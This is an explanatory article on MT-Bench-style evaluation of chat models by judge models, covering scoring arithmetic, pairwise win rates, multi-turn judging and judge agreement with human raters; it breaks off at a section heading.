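# MT-Bench-style evaluation of language model answers: what judge models detect, where their scores err, and what small differences mean

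## How an MT-Bench-style test produces a score

An MT-Bench-style evaluation tests chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT, on questions that mostly have no single right answer. Every model answers the same list of questions. Another language model, the judge model, either scores each answer or picks the better of two, and simple arithmetic turns these verdicts into one number per model. The method takes its name from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Researchers usually call the general approach "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM means large language model).

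### Why a program cannot mark the answers

Many older benchmarks ask questions with one short correct answer. In MMLU, for example, a large multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, a program compares the letter the model chose with the letter in the answer key. This method doesn't work for tasks such as writing a travel post or explaining fiscal policy, because two excellent answers may not share a sentence. Automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE compare longer texts by counting the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference text, but Zheng and colleagues considered them ineffective for open-ended questions. Such measures give a low score to a good answer in different words and a high score to a near-copy of the reference with one crucial "not" added.

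People can mark such answers, but this costs money. For the original MT-Bench study, the researchers recruited mostly graduate students and paid them $20 to judge 20 questions, or around $35 an hour. A developer can afford that once, but much less easily when comparing every intermediate version of a model during training.

Another worry was that exams like MMLU miss what users value in a chat assistant. Zheng and colleagues took LLaMA-7B, which had no training in conversation, and trained it further on about 3,000 selected conversations. Its MMLU score rose only from 35.2 to 37.3 percent, while its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10. The model may have become far more useful to talk to, or it may have picked up a style that the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, happened to like. The researchers described the gain as a style that GPT-4 prefers, and that people approximately prefer too.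 A score of this kind doesn't show how closely those two preferences match until someone checks it against human raters.

### The questions

The 80 questions fall into eight categories of ten questions each: writing, roleplay, extraction (pulling information out of a given text), reasoning, math, coding, knowledge of science and engineering, and knowledge of the humanities and social sciences. LMSYS, the research group behind MT-Bench and the public voting site Chatbot Arena, wrote the questions by hand. Its *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) explains that the categories came from the prompts people typed into Chatbot Arena during the site's first two months.

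Each question has two turns. The model answers the first, then receives a follow-up that builds on its answer. One writing question begins "Compose an engaging travel blog post about a recent trip to Hawaii" and asks for cultural experiences and sights. The follow-up reads, "Rewrite your previous response. Start every sentence with the letter A." Anyone can check whether the rewritten post follows that rule, but the quality of both posts is a matter of taste.

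Other questions are less open. A math question gives the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), which is 0. The follow-up asks for an x at which f(x) = 0, so a model that got the first turn right has already found the answer. To score these answers, a judge needs the correct solution, and the quality of the prose matters little. MT-Bench's total score averages both kinds of task.

### What the judge model reads and writes

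Zheng and colleagues described three ways of judging, each with its own short prompt. The wording of these prompts determines much of what the final score means.

In single-answer grading, the judge model sees one question and one answer. The prompt asks it to act as an impartial judge and consider factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It must write a short explanation before giving a rating from 1 to 10. The prompt doesn't describe what a 5 or an 8 looks like or assign weights to the six qualities, so the judge has to decide for itself how, for example, a dull but accurate answer compares with a lively one that contains a small error. Zheng and colleagues concluded from GPT-4's results that it has a fairly stable internal standard, but warned that absolute ratings are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

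In pairwise comparison, the judge receives the question and two answers, labelled Assistant A and Assistant B. The prompt lists the same six qualities and instructs the judge to choose the assistant that follows the user's instructions and answers the question better. It also tells the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. The judge again writes an explanation first, then chooses A, B or a tie. Order and length can still affect its verdict despite the instructions to ignore them. The prompt for single-answer grading has no such list and only tells the judge to be as objective as possible, although length could also affect a rating.

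Reference-guided grading adds a model solution to the prompt for questions with a right answer, and can be combined with either of the other two modes. The judge is told to consider only correctness and helpfulness, compare each answer with the reference, and identify and correct mistakes. Zheng and colleagues introduced this method because GPT-4 could approve a wrong solution to a simple math problem that it could solve when asked separately. They first asked the judge to work out its own solution before comparing, but it sometimes copied the error from the answer it was grading. They therefore had the judge solve the problem without seeing any answers, and then pasted that solution into the prompt as the reference.

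*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) notes that these GPT-4 references cover math, reasoning and coding in the public version of MT-Bench. Those categories make up 30 of the 80 questions. A GPT-4 reference can itself be wrong, and the judge might then mark down a correct answer.

For the second turn, the judge reads the whole conversation, with an instruction to concentrate on the answer to the follow-up.

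The last step is to extract the verdict from the judge's text. The prompts tell the judge to end its explanation with a number, or the letter A, B or C (for a tie), inside double square brackets. A program searches for the brackets and discards the rest. In the 2023 tests of answer order, every GPT-4 verdict followed this format. Weaker models followed it less reliably. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, produced output in the wrong format in 22.5 percent of cases with the standard pairwise prompt, and in 78.8 percent when the prompt asked for two scores. Often it said which answer was better in an ordinary sentence, which the program could not process.

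Stronger judge models can still fail to return a score. Many current models produce a long chain of reasoning before they reply, and Anand found that such judges silently returned nothing when the limit on output length left room only for a score. In one part of the study, a judge returned so many empty replies that Anand had to drop it, which also removed 12 of the 50 questions. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) treats a comparison as missing for a judge if the judge's verdict is unreadable or if it refuses to give one. That rule is sensible, but it is harmless only if the missing cases resemble the others. If judges fail mostly on long or difficult answers, the average will give too much weight to easier ones.

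Researchers also change the prompts, so two scores labeled "MT-Bench" may come from different procedures. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on training models from preference data, kept the scale from 1 to 10 but adapted the prompt so that the judge returns only a number. The original prompt asks for an explanation first, which may help because a language model writes in order and can draw on the explanation when it gives the rating. Removing the explanation saves money but may change the ratings, so scores from the two prompts may not be directly comparable.

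The scoring protocol can affect how much of the variation in scores reflects differences between systems, which is what a benchmark is meant to measure. Anand had the same eight judge models score 38 systems on 33 MT-Bench questions under two protocols. One used a generic instruction and a scale from 0 to 5. The other used MT-Bench's own prompts, its scale from 1 to 10 and its reference answers. Differences between systems accounted for 4.8 percent of the total variance in scores under the generic protocol and 8.4 percent under MT-Bench's. The rest came from other sources, including the question and the judge. Since the questions and systems were identical, the increase must come from the protocol, but the prompt, scale and references all changed together, so we can't tell which of them helped.

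### From verdicts to one number

Single-answer grading needs very little mathematics. The judge gives one score to each of two turns for each of 80 questions, and the MT-Bench score is their mean:

MT-Bench score = (sum of all turn scores) / 160

On the first leaderboard, according to LMSYS, Vicuna-13B averaged 6.81 on first turns and 5.96 on second turns, and its published score of 6.39 is the mean of the two. GPT-4 averaged 8.96 and 9.03, for a score of 8.99. A difference of 0.1 between two models amounts to 16 rating points over 160 answers, so a judge can produce the whole gap by rating 16 of one model's answers one point higher. Each category score is based on only 20 ratings.

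Pairwise comparison yields wins, losses and ties, and the usual summary is the win rate. With W wins and T ties in N comparisons, and ties counted as half a win, it is

win rate = (W + T/2) / N

Some authors exclude ties and divide the wins by the wins plus losses. When there are ties, this method agrees with counting each tie as half a win only at 50 percent. For example, a system with 30 wins, 10 losses and 60 ties has a win rate of 60 percent if ties count as half a win and 75 percent if they are excluded, so a published win rate is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were handled.

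A careful evaluation runs each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers. Under the rule that Zheng and colleagues adopted, a system wins only if the judge prefers it both times. Every other result is a tie, including when the judge switches its preference after the swap. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* applies the same rule in 2026, with current models as judges. The rule is cautious, but it can hide differences between systems. If a judge always preferred the first answer, every comparison would be a tie and every system would score exactly 50 percent. This would give no system an unfair advantage, but the test would not distinguish between them. A milder preference for the first answer pulls win rates towards 50 percent.

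Evaluators can also assign positions at random and trust that the effect of order evens out over many questions, or they can average the verdicts from both orders. If a system wins in one order and ties in the other, averaging gives it 0.75 for that question, while the strict rule gives it 0.5.

The software that LMSYS released with MT-Bench can grade each answer on its own, compare every system with one baseline, or compare all possible pairs of systems, according to a copy of its instructions on OpenI. These options require very different numbers of calls to the judge model. For 30 systems, single-answer grading takes 30 × 160 = 4,800 calls. Comparing 29 of them with the thirtieth, in both orders, takes 9,280, and comparing all 435 pairs in both orders takes 139,200. This is why Zheng and colleagues used single-answer grading for the published scores, even though they thought it might miss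 subtle differences between two particular systems.

With many pairs, a plain win rate also depends on the strength of the opponents. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this by giving each system a positive strength and assuming that a system with strength a beats one with strength b with probability

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

A program then finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most likely, which puts two systems on a common scale even if no judge compared them directly.

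### Four questions, two rankings

Whether a test uses scores or comparisons can determine which system ranks higher. In an invented example, systems X and Y each answer four single-turn questions. The judge model scores every answer from 1 to 10. It also compares the two systems' answers to each question twice, once in each order.

| Question | Score of X | Score of Y | Preferred when X comes first | Preferred when Y comes first | Result |
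|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | X | X | X wins |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | X | X | X wins |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | X | Y | tie |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | Y | Y | Y wins |

Y is better under single-answer grading, with a mean of 32/4 = 8.0 against 28/4 = 7.0 for X. X is better under pairwise comparison, where two wins and a tie in four comparisons give it a score of (2 + 0.5)/4 = 62.5 percent. The corresponding ratio of X's Bradley-Terry strength to Y's is 5 to 3.

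Converting the judge's scores into verdicts, question by question, gives the same two wins for X, one tie and one win for Y, so its scores and verdicts are consistent. The mean and the win rate disagree because the mean counts the size of each difference, while the win rate counts only which answer was ahead. In the mean, X's poor answer to question 4 outweighs its two narrow wins. Someone choosing an assistant for work in which a bad answer does real damage would have reason to prefer Y. The win rate is more useful for finding out which assistant's answers a user would pick more often.

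A compromise is to have the judge rate how clear each preference is. For example, a clear win could count as 1, a slight win as 0.75, a tie as 0.5, a slight loss as 0.25 and a clear loss as 0. X would then get 0.75 on each of the first two questions, 0.5 on the third (a slight win in one order and a slight loss in the other) and 0 on the fourth. The total is 2 out of 4, or 50 percent, so the systems now tie even though the judge's preferences are the same as before.

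Some evidence suggests that judge models are better at comparing answers than at scoring them. Anand ran a pairwise experiment in which four judges compared a dozen systems with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 24 questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. Differences between systems made up 35.7 percent of the variance in the verdicts, far more than when judges gave scores. Some of this was due to including 2023 models alongside much newer ones. Without the 2023 models, the share fell to between 17.5 and 19.8 percent, depending on the order of the answers. The pairwise experiment was also much smaller than the scoring one and used different questions, so the ratio between their results is only rough. The direction makes sense, though, because a judge can decide which of two answers is better without deciding what a score of 7 means.

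### AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena

Two well-known benchmarks related to MT-Bench have used pairwise comparison from the start. Both are single-turn, meaning the model gets one prompt and writes one answer.

AlpacaEval, now in its second version, has 805 prompts. A judge model compares each answer with a fixed reference model's answer, and the result is a win rate. A later variant adjusts that rate for answer length.

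Arena-Hard's prompts went through a stricter selection, which *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (LMSYS, 2024) describes. LMSYS started with 200,000 prompts that users had sent to Chatbot Arena and used software to sort them into more than 4,000 topics. A language model then checked each prompt against seven criteria, such as whether it asks for something specific, requires knowledge of a field or involves solving a problem. Greetings and vague requests scored low, while game programming and mathematical proofs scored high. LMSYS then drew two prompts from each of the 250 best topics, for a total of 500. The selection leans heavily towards technical work, so a high score mostly reflects how well a model handles demanding technical requests.

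The judge compares every system's answer with one from the same baseline model, a March 2023 version of GPT-4. It chooses from five verdicts: one answer is much better, slightly better, about equal, slightly worse or much worse. The extra grades are meant to make a heavy defeat count more than a narrow one. Li, Chiang and colleagues add in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, the fuller paper on the project, that the judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, an idea that goes back to the math prompts of MT-Bench. The judge makes each comparison in both orders, for 1,000 judgments per system.

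LMSYS fits Bradley-Terry strengths to all of these comparisons and converts them into an estimated win rate against the baseline. If the model has strength m and the baseline has strength b, the formula above gives m / (m + b), so the baseline always scores 50 percent. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 60.4 on the first leaderboard, which means the judge would pick its answers over the baseline's about 60 percent of the time. Running the test cost about $25 per model in 2024, compared with $10 for MT-Bench.

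Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a database entry with results for 72 systems on all 500 prompts, records each result more simply, as a number from 0 to 1 in steps of an eighth. Spacing the five verdicts evenly and averaging over both orders, as in the invented example, would give the same values. Arena-Hard has since moved to a second version. According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, a summary of the project's software, it has 500 new difficult prompts and 250 for creative writing, and uses GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judge models.

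Chatbot Arena ranks models by human votes instead of a judge model's scores. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. LMSYS (2024) reported that the site opened in May 2023 and had gathered over 800,000 votes on more than 90 models by the following March. Designers of automatic benchmarks compare their results with its rankings because the votes come from people asking their own questions. However, these people are volunteers, and nobody checks whether they noticed a factual error before voting.

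On the first leaderboard to include MT-Bench, MT-Bench scores and Chatbot Arena votes ranked some models differently. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 7.94 on MT-Bench and Anthropic's Claude-v1 scored 7.90, a difference of six or seven rating points in total over 160 answers. Claude-v1 led in the Arena votes, with an Elo rating of 1178 to GPT-3.5-turbo's 1130. Elo ratings are equivalent to Bradley-Terry strengths on a logarithmic scale, and a 48-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 57 percent. The judge model and the voters had seen different questions, so neither result refutes the other.

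### What MT-Bench is used for in 2026

MT-Bench had little room to rank the best models from the beginning, because GPT-4 scored 8.99 out of 10 in June 2023. That left about one point for every stronger model since. Anand also looked at ten current frontier models alone, on MT-Bench, Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 and a fourth set of specially selected questions. On three of the four sets, differences between these models accounted for only 1.9 to 4.2 percent of the variance in scores. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), which presents a toolkit for testing conversation, reports that current models scored too much alike on MT-Bench-101 for the results to separate them. MT-Bench-101 is a different set of questions with a similar name and purpose, so this result is at most a hint about MT-Bench itself.

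Researchers still use MT-Bench to compare variants of smaller models. *SP^2DPO* uses it to evaluate training methods. In a sample of papers from 2024 to 2026, Anand found 60 claimed improvements on rating scales that allowed a comparison, and 17 of them were on MT-Bench.

Researchers also increasingly use MT-Bench to test the judge models themselves. The original study collected about 3,000 votes by human experts on pairs of answers, and anyone can give the same pairs to a new judge model and check whether it agrees with the humans. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, call MT-Bench the most widely used benchmark for this purpose. In March and April 2026, they tested 21 judge models from nine providers, including the newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at the time, on 2,391 of its comparisons. *BayesJudge* (2026) uses 303 MT-Bench comparisons, each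 with exactly two human votes, to test a method for combining human and machine judgments.

*CyclicJudge* (2026) uses only the 80 questions, not the human votes. Five models each answered every question ten times, and the same five models then scored every answer. This gives 4,000 scores per model and makes it possible to measure how much a result depends on the choice of judge.

The weakness of the human votes in this new role is their age. They compare answers from six 2023 models, ranging from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant and scored 2.61. Many of those pairs are easy to decide. Doing well on them shows that a judge model can tell a good answer from a poor one, but judges in 2026 usually have to choose between two good answers.

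## Judging the second turn of a conversation

Half of the 160 ratings in an MT-Bench score are for answers to follow-ups, and a judge model needs the first turn to rate them. In one follow-up, the model must rewrite its blog post about Hawaii with every sentence starting with A. A judge given only the second post can check the starting letters, but not whether the post is a rewrite of the first. In pairwise comparison, the judge also has to match each follow-up answer to the right first answer, because "your previous response" refers to a different text for each assistant.

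### One prompt per turn, or whole conversations

Zheng and colleagues tried two layouts. One split the turns into two prompts, and the other put both complete conversations into a single prompt, with Assistant A's first.

One failure shows why MT-Bench gives the judge both turns in a single prompt. A user asked for five artworks that could become interactive experiences for children, and then wrote, "Write a concrete plan for your second example. Include budget estimates." Assistant A's second example was Salvador Dalí's *The Persistence of Memory*, so it planned an experience around that painting, with a budget of $5,000. Assistant B planned one around the *Mona Lisa*. When the turns were in separate prompts, GPT-4 wrote that the second example was the *Mona Lisa*, which came from B's list, and gave B the win. B's plan may have been better, but GPT-4 preferred it for the wrong reason.

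When the prompt contains the full conversations, each plan follows the list it refers to. Zheng and colleagues reported that this greatly reduced the confusion, but gave no error rate for either layout. In their appendix, the prompt for reference-guided scoring includes the instruction to concentrate on the follow-up, but the pairwise prompt there does not. Without that instruction, a judge could reasonably favour the assistant with the better first answer, and the first turn would then count twice.

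More recent evidence supports the idea that a judge needs the right context, not just more of it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared how well a judge found errors in an answer when it saw different material alongside it. Adding the source the model had used to produce the answer raised the share of errors found by 32 percentage points. Adding a plausible but wrong document of the same length raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. In the Dalí case, A's own list corresponds to the source, and B's list to the plausible but wrong document.

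### What a scripted follow-up leaves out

MT-Bench fixes its follow-ups in advance, so every system receives the same second message whatever it wrote first. A person who spotted a mistake in the first answer would probably point it out, but a fixed follow-up contains no such correction. A model that gets f(2) wrong in the math question therefore starts the follow-up without the hint that the correct value gives. The same message can also be harder for some models than for others, since a model that wrote a long Hawaii post has more sentences to rewrite than one that wrote a short post.

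Errors carry over from turn to turn. In *MT-Eval*, Kwan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on 168 conversations of about seven turns each, some of them MT-Bench questions extended with three more follow-ups. For three of the four types of conversation, they also posed each request on its own, with the context it needed. GPT-4 graded most answers from 1 to 10, and simple rules scored the rest. GPT-4's own average was 9.17 on the separate requests and 8.84 in conversation, while Llama-2-chat-13B's fell from 7.55 to 5.47.

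The researchers then read 200 answers with especially large gaps. In 96 of them, errors from earlier turns had misled the model, and in 99 it had ignored an earlier instruction. The other five were errors in the evaluation. Because these were the worst cases, the proportions don't describe ordinary answers.

Newer models lose less on this test. *ConsistentChat* (2025) reports gaps of only 0.06 to 0.23 points for three larger Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 models. However, its comparison leaves out the tasks where Llama-2-chat-13B had lost the most, which require a model to remember something from the start of the conversation.

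### Agreement with human raters on each turn

In the original MT-Bench study, people voted on the first and then the second answers in the same conversations. The table shows how often two raters gave the same verdict.

| Raters | First turn, with ties | Second turn, with ties | First turn, without ties | Second turn, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (pairwise comparison) and a human | 66% | 66% | 85% | 85% |
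| GPT-4 (single-answer grading) and a human | 60% | 59% | 85% | 84% |
| Two humans | 63% | 67% | 81% | 82% |

GPT-4 matched human votes about as well on follow-ups as on opening questions. The follow-ups were worth including because people preferred Claude and GPT-3.5 more often on the second turn than on the first.

These averages don't show that GPT-4 always read the history correctly. A mix-up like the one over the *Mona Lisa* can only happen when the follow-up refers to something specific in the earlier answer, so a few such errors would barely change the averages. Many of the pairs also matched a strong model with a weak one, so a judge could often pick the better second answer without looking at the first. GPT-4's agreement with the researchers' own votes, excluding ties, fell from 92 percent on the first turn to 88 percent on the second, but with only about 200 votes per turn this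 could be chance.

### Prepared histories and the lowest score

A test can stop errors from carrying over by replacing the model's earlier answers with good ones. *MT-Bench-101* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this for 1,388 conversations with 4,208 turns, which GPT-4 generated and human annotators screened. At every turn, the tested model receives a prepared history and writes only the next reply, so all models respond to the same text. In one of the 13 tasks, the user wrongly disputes a correct answer and the model has to stand by it.

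The drawback of a prepared history is that a model can imitate the good answers in it. On two of the tasks, the researchers gave a small model, ChatGLM3-6B, either the prepared history or its own earlier replies. Its scores rose over the conversation with the prepared history and fell with its own replies. Users would see a model continue from its own replies, but a prepared history makes it easier to compare single replies.

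Bai and colleagues also changed the scoring by giving GPT-4 separate guidelines for each task and using the lowest turn score as the conversation's score, because one bad reply can spoil everything that follows. A conversation with scores of 9, 9 and 2 gets a 2, although its mean is 6.7. On 100 conversations rated by five experts, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 87 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 80 percent of the time. GPT-4's agreement with the experts fell to 77 percent without the guidelines and to 75 percent when the mean was used instead of the minimum. The sample is small, but the rule for combining turns seems to matter about as much as the instructions to the judge. One weakness of using the minimum is that the judge has more chances to give a low rating by accident in a longer conversation.

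### A yes/no question for each conversation

A judge with the full history still has to find the earlier detail that makes the last answer right or wrong. In *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), the annotators who wrote the test find that detail for the judge. The test has 273 conversations of up to ten turns, each ending with a message that the tested model must answer. In one, a user looking for a restaurant mentions a girlfriend's nut allergy and later asks for dessert recipes to make for her. The annotators ask the judge whether any of the recipes contains nuts, which it can answer from the final reply alone.

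Other conversations test whether a model still follows an instruction from the first turn, returns to the correct earlier version of a document, or stays consistent when the user contradicts it.

When judges read the whole conversation and received only general criteria for the type of task, they agreed with human raters on 37 percent of the answers. The specific questions raised agreement to 94 percent.

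The 37 percent is a strange baseline, though, because tossing a coin would give about 50 percent agreement on a pass/fail verdict. The human raters passed fewer than a quarter of the answers, so a judge that failed every answer would have agreed with them more than three quarters of the time. It also follows that the judge with general criteria passed an answer that the humans failed in more than a third of all cases. The specific questions corrected a very lenient judge and still did better than failing every answer, but that improvement is much smaller than the rise from 37 to 94 percent.

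The researchers also left out conversations whose yes/no question was too hard for current judges, so the 94 percent applies to cases chosen partly because a model could judge them. Each question covers only one requirement, so a nut-free recipe that tastes awful would pass. Annotators also needed about 74 minutes per conversation, even when they started from a machine-written draft.

Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-MultiTurn*, use many criteria per conversation instead of one. Their 209 Chinese conversations run from 12 to 76 turns and have 6,317 criteria in total. If criterion i has weight wᵢ, the main score is

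score = (sum of wᵢ over the criteria met) / (sum of all wᵢ)

A stricter score is 1 if the answer meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. Three of the six task types also have a "gate", a requirement so important that failing it sets both scores to zero. In one example, the user mentions a cat early on and asks for flower recommendations more than 40 turns later. An answer that includes lilies, which are toxic to cats, scores zero on both, however good its other suggestions are. A judge giving one overall rating might take off only a point or two.

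GPT-5.5, the best of the 22 model configurations tested, met every requirement in 41.1 percent of its answers. Ye and colleagues note that frontier models now score above 9 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The harder test leaves far more room to tell strong models apart, but the gap between the two numbers doesn't show a fall in quality, because the team selected its tasks partly for difficulty.

There is also some evidence that judges handle yes/no decisions better than ratings. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn, and all five agreed in about a quarter of cases. In those cases, a judge model matched them 93 percent of the time with a yes/no verdict but only 63 percent of the time on a rating scale. Part of the gap arises because a scale offers more ways to disagree. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn evaluation,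 reports that there is still no common standard for such criteria.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

An MT-Bench follow-up is a complete new request, even when it refers to the previous answer. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) calls such conversations "episodic" because an evaluator can treat each turn as a separate task. However, people often start with a vague request and fill in the details later.

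To imitate this, the researchers took 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces. For example, a word problem about making 60 snowballs becomes five pieces. The first asks only how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and the others add his speed, his target and how fast the snowballs melt. A language model plays the user and reveals at most one piece per turn.

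Across 15 models, six tasks and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39 percent lower when the instruction was split across several messages than when the models got it all at once. The new wording did not cause the loss, because models that received all the pieces in a single message kept about 95 percent of their original performance. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to lower performance. The models tended to guess the missing details, commit to an early answer and then build on it. Their best attempts got only somewhat worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled.

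MT-Bench also has two turns, but it rarely creates this situation. When Laban and colleagues split a translation task so that each message only added sentences to translate, the two models they tested showed no clear decline. The number of turns seems to matter less than whether new information changes the whole answer.

Only the summarization task used a judge model. For the other tasks, programs ran the code or compared answers with known solutions. These checks make the finding more secure, but they also limit the study to tasks with checkable answers. The researchers left open whether models get lost in the same way in creative writing.

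Tests from 2026 still find that models do worse later in a conversation, and that this can change which model looks better. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B led Gemma by 5.1 points on complete requests but lost that lead when the information came in pieces. On real patients' questions in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's average judge score dropped from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the first follow-up. Some of that drop may come from harder follow-up questions.

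Model rankings don't always change much after the first turn. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which checks replies for undesirable behaviour such as flattery, found a correlation of 0.73 between rankings on opening turns and rankings on longer conversations (1 would mean the same order). However, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fifth place to 11th, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from sixth to 14th.

### Judges on longer conversations

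*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested judge models on pairs of generated conversations about the same document. One conversation in each pair had a flaw planted in one turn, such as a reply that contradicts an earlier claim or forgets an instruction. The judge had to name the better conversation, the faulty turn and the type of flaw, and got credit only if all three were right. This matters because a judge that only has to pick the better conversation will be right half the time by guessing.

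The 21 judges' Elo ratings ranged from 1959 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 762 for the small open model gpt-oss-20b. Under the Bradley-Terry model behind these ratings, the best judge's odds of getting a given pair right were about a thousand times the weakest judge's. Weak judges also overused one diagnosis, "evasion", the weakest by about 42 percentage points. GPT-5.5, which had written the conversations, ranked second. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh, but the order of the 19 judges other than these two hardly changed.

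The researchers tried four new prompts on Claude Opus 4.7, and none raised it to the level of the older Opus 4.6. They concluded that changing the judge helps more than rewriting the prompt. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the material a judge is given matters more than the choice of judge. The two results are compatible because the new prompts changed the judge's instructions and not the material. Better instructions can't supply a missing first turn, and a weak judge may overlook a flaw even when the material includes it.

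In practice, judges can still lack the context they need. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge monitoring an ordering service missed more faults when the evidence was spread over more of the conversation. In one case, a customer wrote "confirm my order", referring to a proposal from three turns earlier. The agent lost track of that proposal, but the judge could not detect the error because it was scoring only the last turn.

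When judges see the conversation, their agreement with people depends on what they are judging. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), a GPT-5 judge and one of the researchers agreed on which reply was better, or that the two were tied, in 74 of 80 cases. *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.68 for whether the agent completed the task and 0.53 for the quality of the dialogue.

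A low kappa doesn't always mean poor judging. *ES-MemEval* (2026), which tests long-term emotional support, reports a kappa of 0.19 for one system's dialogues, although the judge and the human raters gave identical ratings in 86.7 percent of cases. The raters had scored nearly everything highly, so there was little variation for the judge to match.

*ToolTurns* found a rank correlation of just 0.23 between dialogue ratings and task completion, so an agent with pleasant, well-rated replies may still fail to do what the user asked.

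## Agreement between judge models and human raters

The case for judge models rests largely on one result from 2023, when Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with people on more than 80 percent of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other. Researchers still use these figures for comparison. For example, *MindTailor* (2026), which presents an emotional support system, compares its own judge models against the 2023 rate of agreement between humans. The figures are sound, but they depend heavily on which comparisons were included and how the researchers counted agreement.

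### The 2023 study

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B each answered all 80 MT-Bench questions. The 58 raters, mostly graduate students, each judged at least 20 randomly chosen questions without knowing which models had written the answers. Raters received instructions that closely resembled the GPT-4 judge's prompt, but were also asked to use the tie button sparingly. They could look at a reference solution for some questions, such as those in math.

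The resulting 3,000 or so votes average little more than one per possible comparison, since six models form 15 pairs, and 15 pairs × 80 questions × 2 turns gives 2,400 comparisons. Agreement between people can be measured only where a comparison has at least two votes. On the first turn, the agreement figure for two humans is therefore based on 721 votes, compared with 1,343 for GPT-4 and a human.

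Zheng and colleagues defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen raters give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. On first-turn answers, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85 percent of the time when ties were excluded and 66 percent when they were included. Two humans agreed 81 and 63 percent of the time, and random verdicts would agree 50 and 33 percent of the time.

The 85 percent agreement between GPT-4 and humans excludes ties, which removes more than a third of the comparisons and leaves 859 of 1,343. GPT-4 and the human agreed on about 886 of all comparisons and about 730 of those without ties. They therefore agreed on about 156, or roughly a third, of the 484 comparisons where at least one of them called a tie. For two humans, the same calculation gives a little over a quarter. GPT-4 and people usually agreed on which answer was better when both saw a difference,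 but they often disagreed about whether the answers differed in quality.

Leaving out ties also makes weak judges look better. In a second test, on 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with voters 87 percent of the time without ties, Claude 84 percent and GPT-3.5 83 percent. With ties, GPT-4 reached 64 percent and the other two only 53 and 54 percent. The weaker judges more often changed their verdict when the answers swapped places. Such reversals count as ties, so the figures without ties exclude them.

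Excluding ties raises agreement just as much with newer judges. In *MindTailor*, three pairs of judge models agreed on 66 to 76 percent of comparisons with ties included and 82 to 91 percent with ties excluded. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of advertising in chatbot answers, also found that judges differed widely in how often they called ties, which affects any measure of their agreement. An agreement percentage therefore means little without an explanation of how ties were counted.

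### One person against a majority

GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other. An example from Zheng and colleagues shows that a judge can do this by voting with the majority, without judging better than a typical person. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement among the humans is 1/3. If GPT-4 votes A, it agrees with two of the three people, so its agreement with humans is 2/3.

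The same thing happens with larger groups. If a share p of all people prefer the more popular answer, then

agreement of two people = p² + (1 − p)²

agreement of a person with a judge that always picks the popular answer = p

Suppose each person independently picks the better of two answers 90 percent of the time, and the judge always picks it. Two people then agree 82 percent of the time, while the judge agrees with a person 90 percent of the time. So when people agree with each other 81 percent of the time, a judge can agree with them well over 81 percent of the time.

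Zheng and colleagues measured the upper limit on a judge's agreement with human raters by comparing individual human votes with the majority vote on the same question. On the first turn, the two matched 90 percent of the time without ties and 81 percent with ties. GPT-4 agreed with human votes less often, at 85 and 66 percent. The limit is probably a little too high, since each person's own vote helps form the majority, but it is a better standard than the agreement between two people.

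Recent papers still mix the two ways of counting. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people and a judge model chose the more persuasive of two arguments. Two people agreed 56 percent of the time, and the judge matched the human majority 72 percent of the time. The difference is weak evidence about the judge, because a majority is steadier than any one person. A fairer test in the paper removes one person from the group and compares both that person and the judge with the remaining raters. In 84 percent of these tests, the judge agreed with the remaining raters at least as often as the removed person did. This is good evidence that the judge was no worse than a typical rater, although the raters themselves agreed only slightly more often than chance.

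### Close and distant systems

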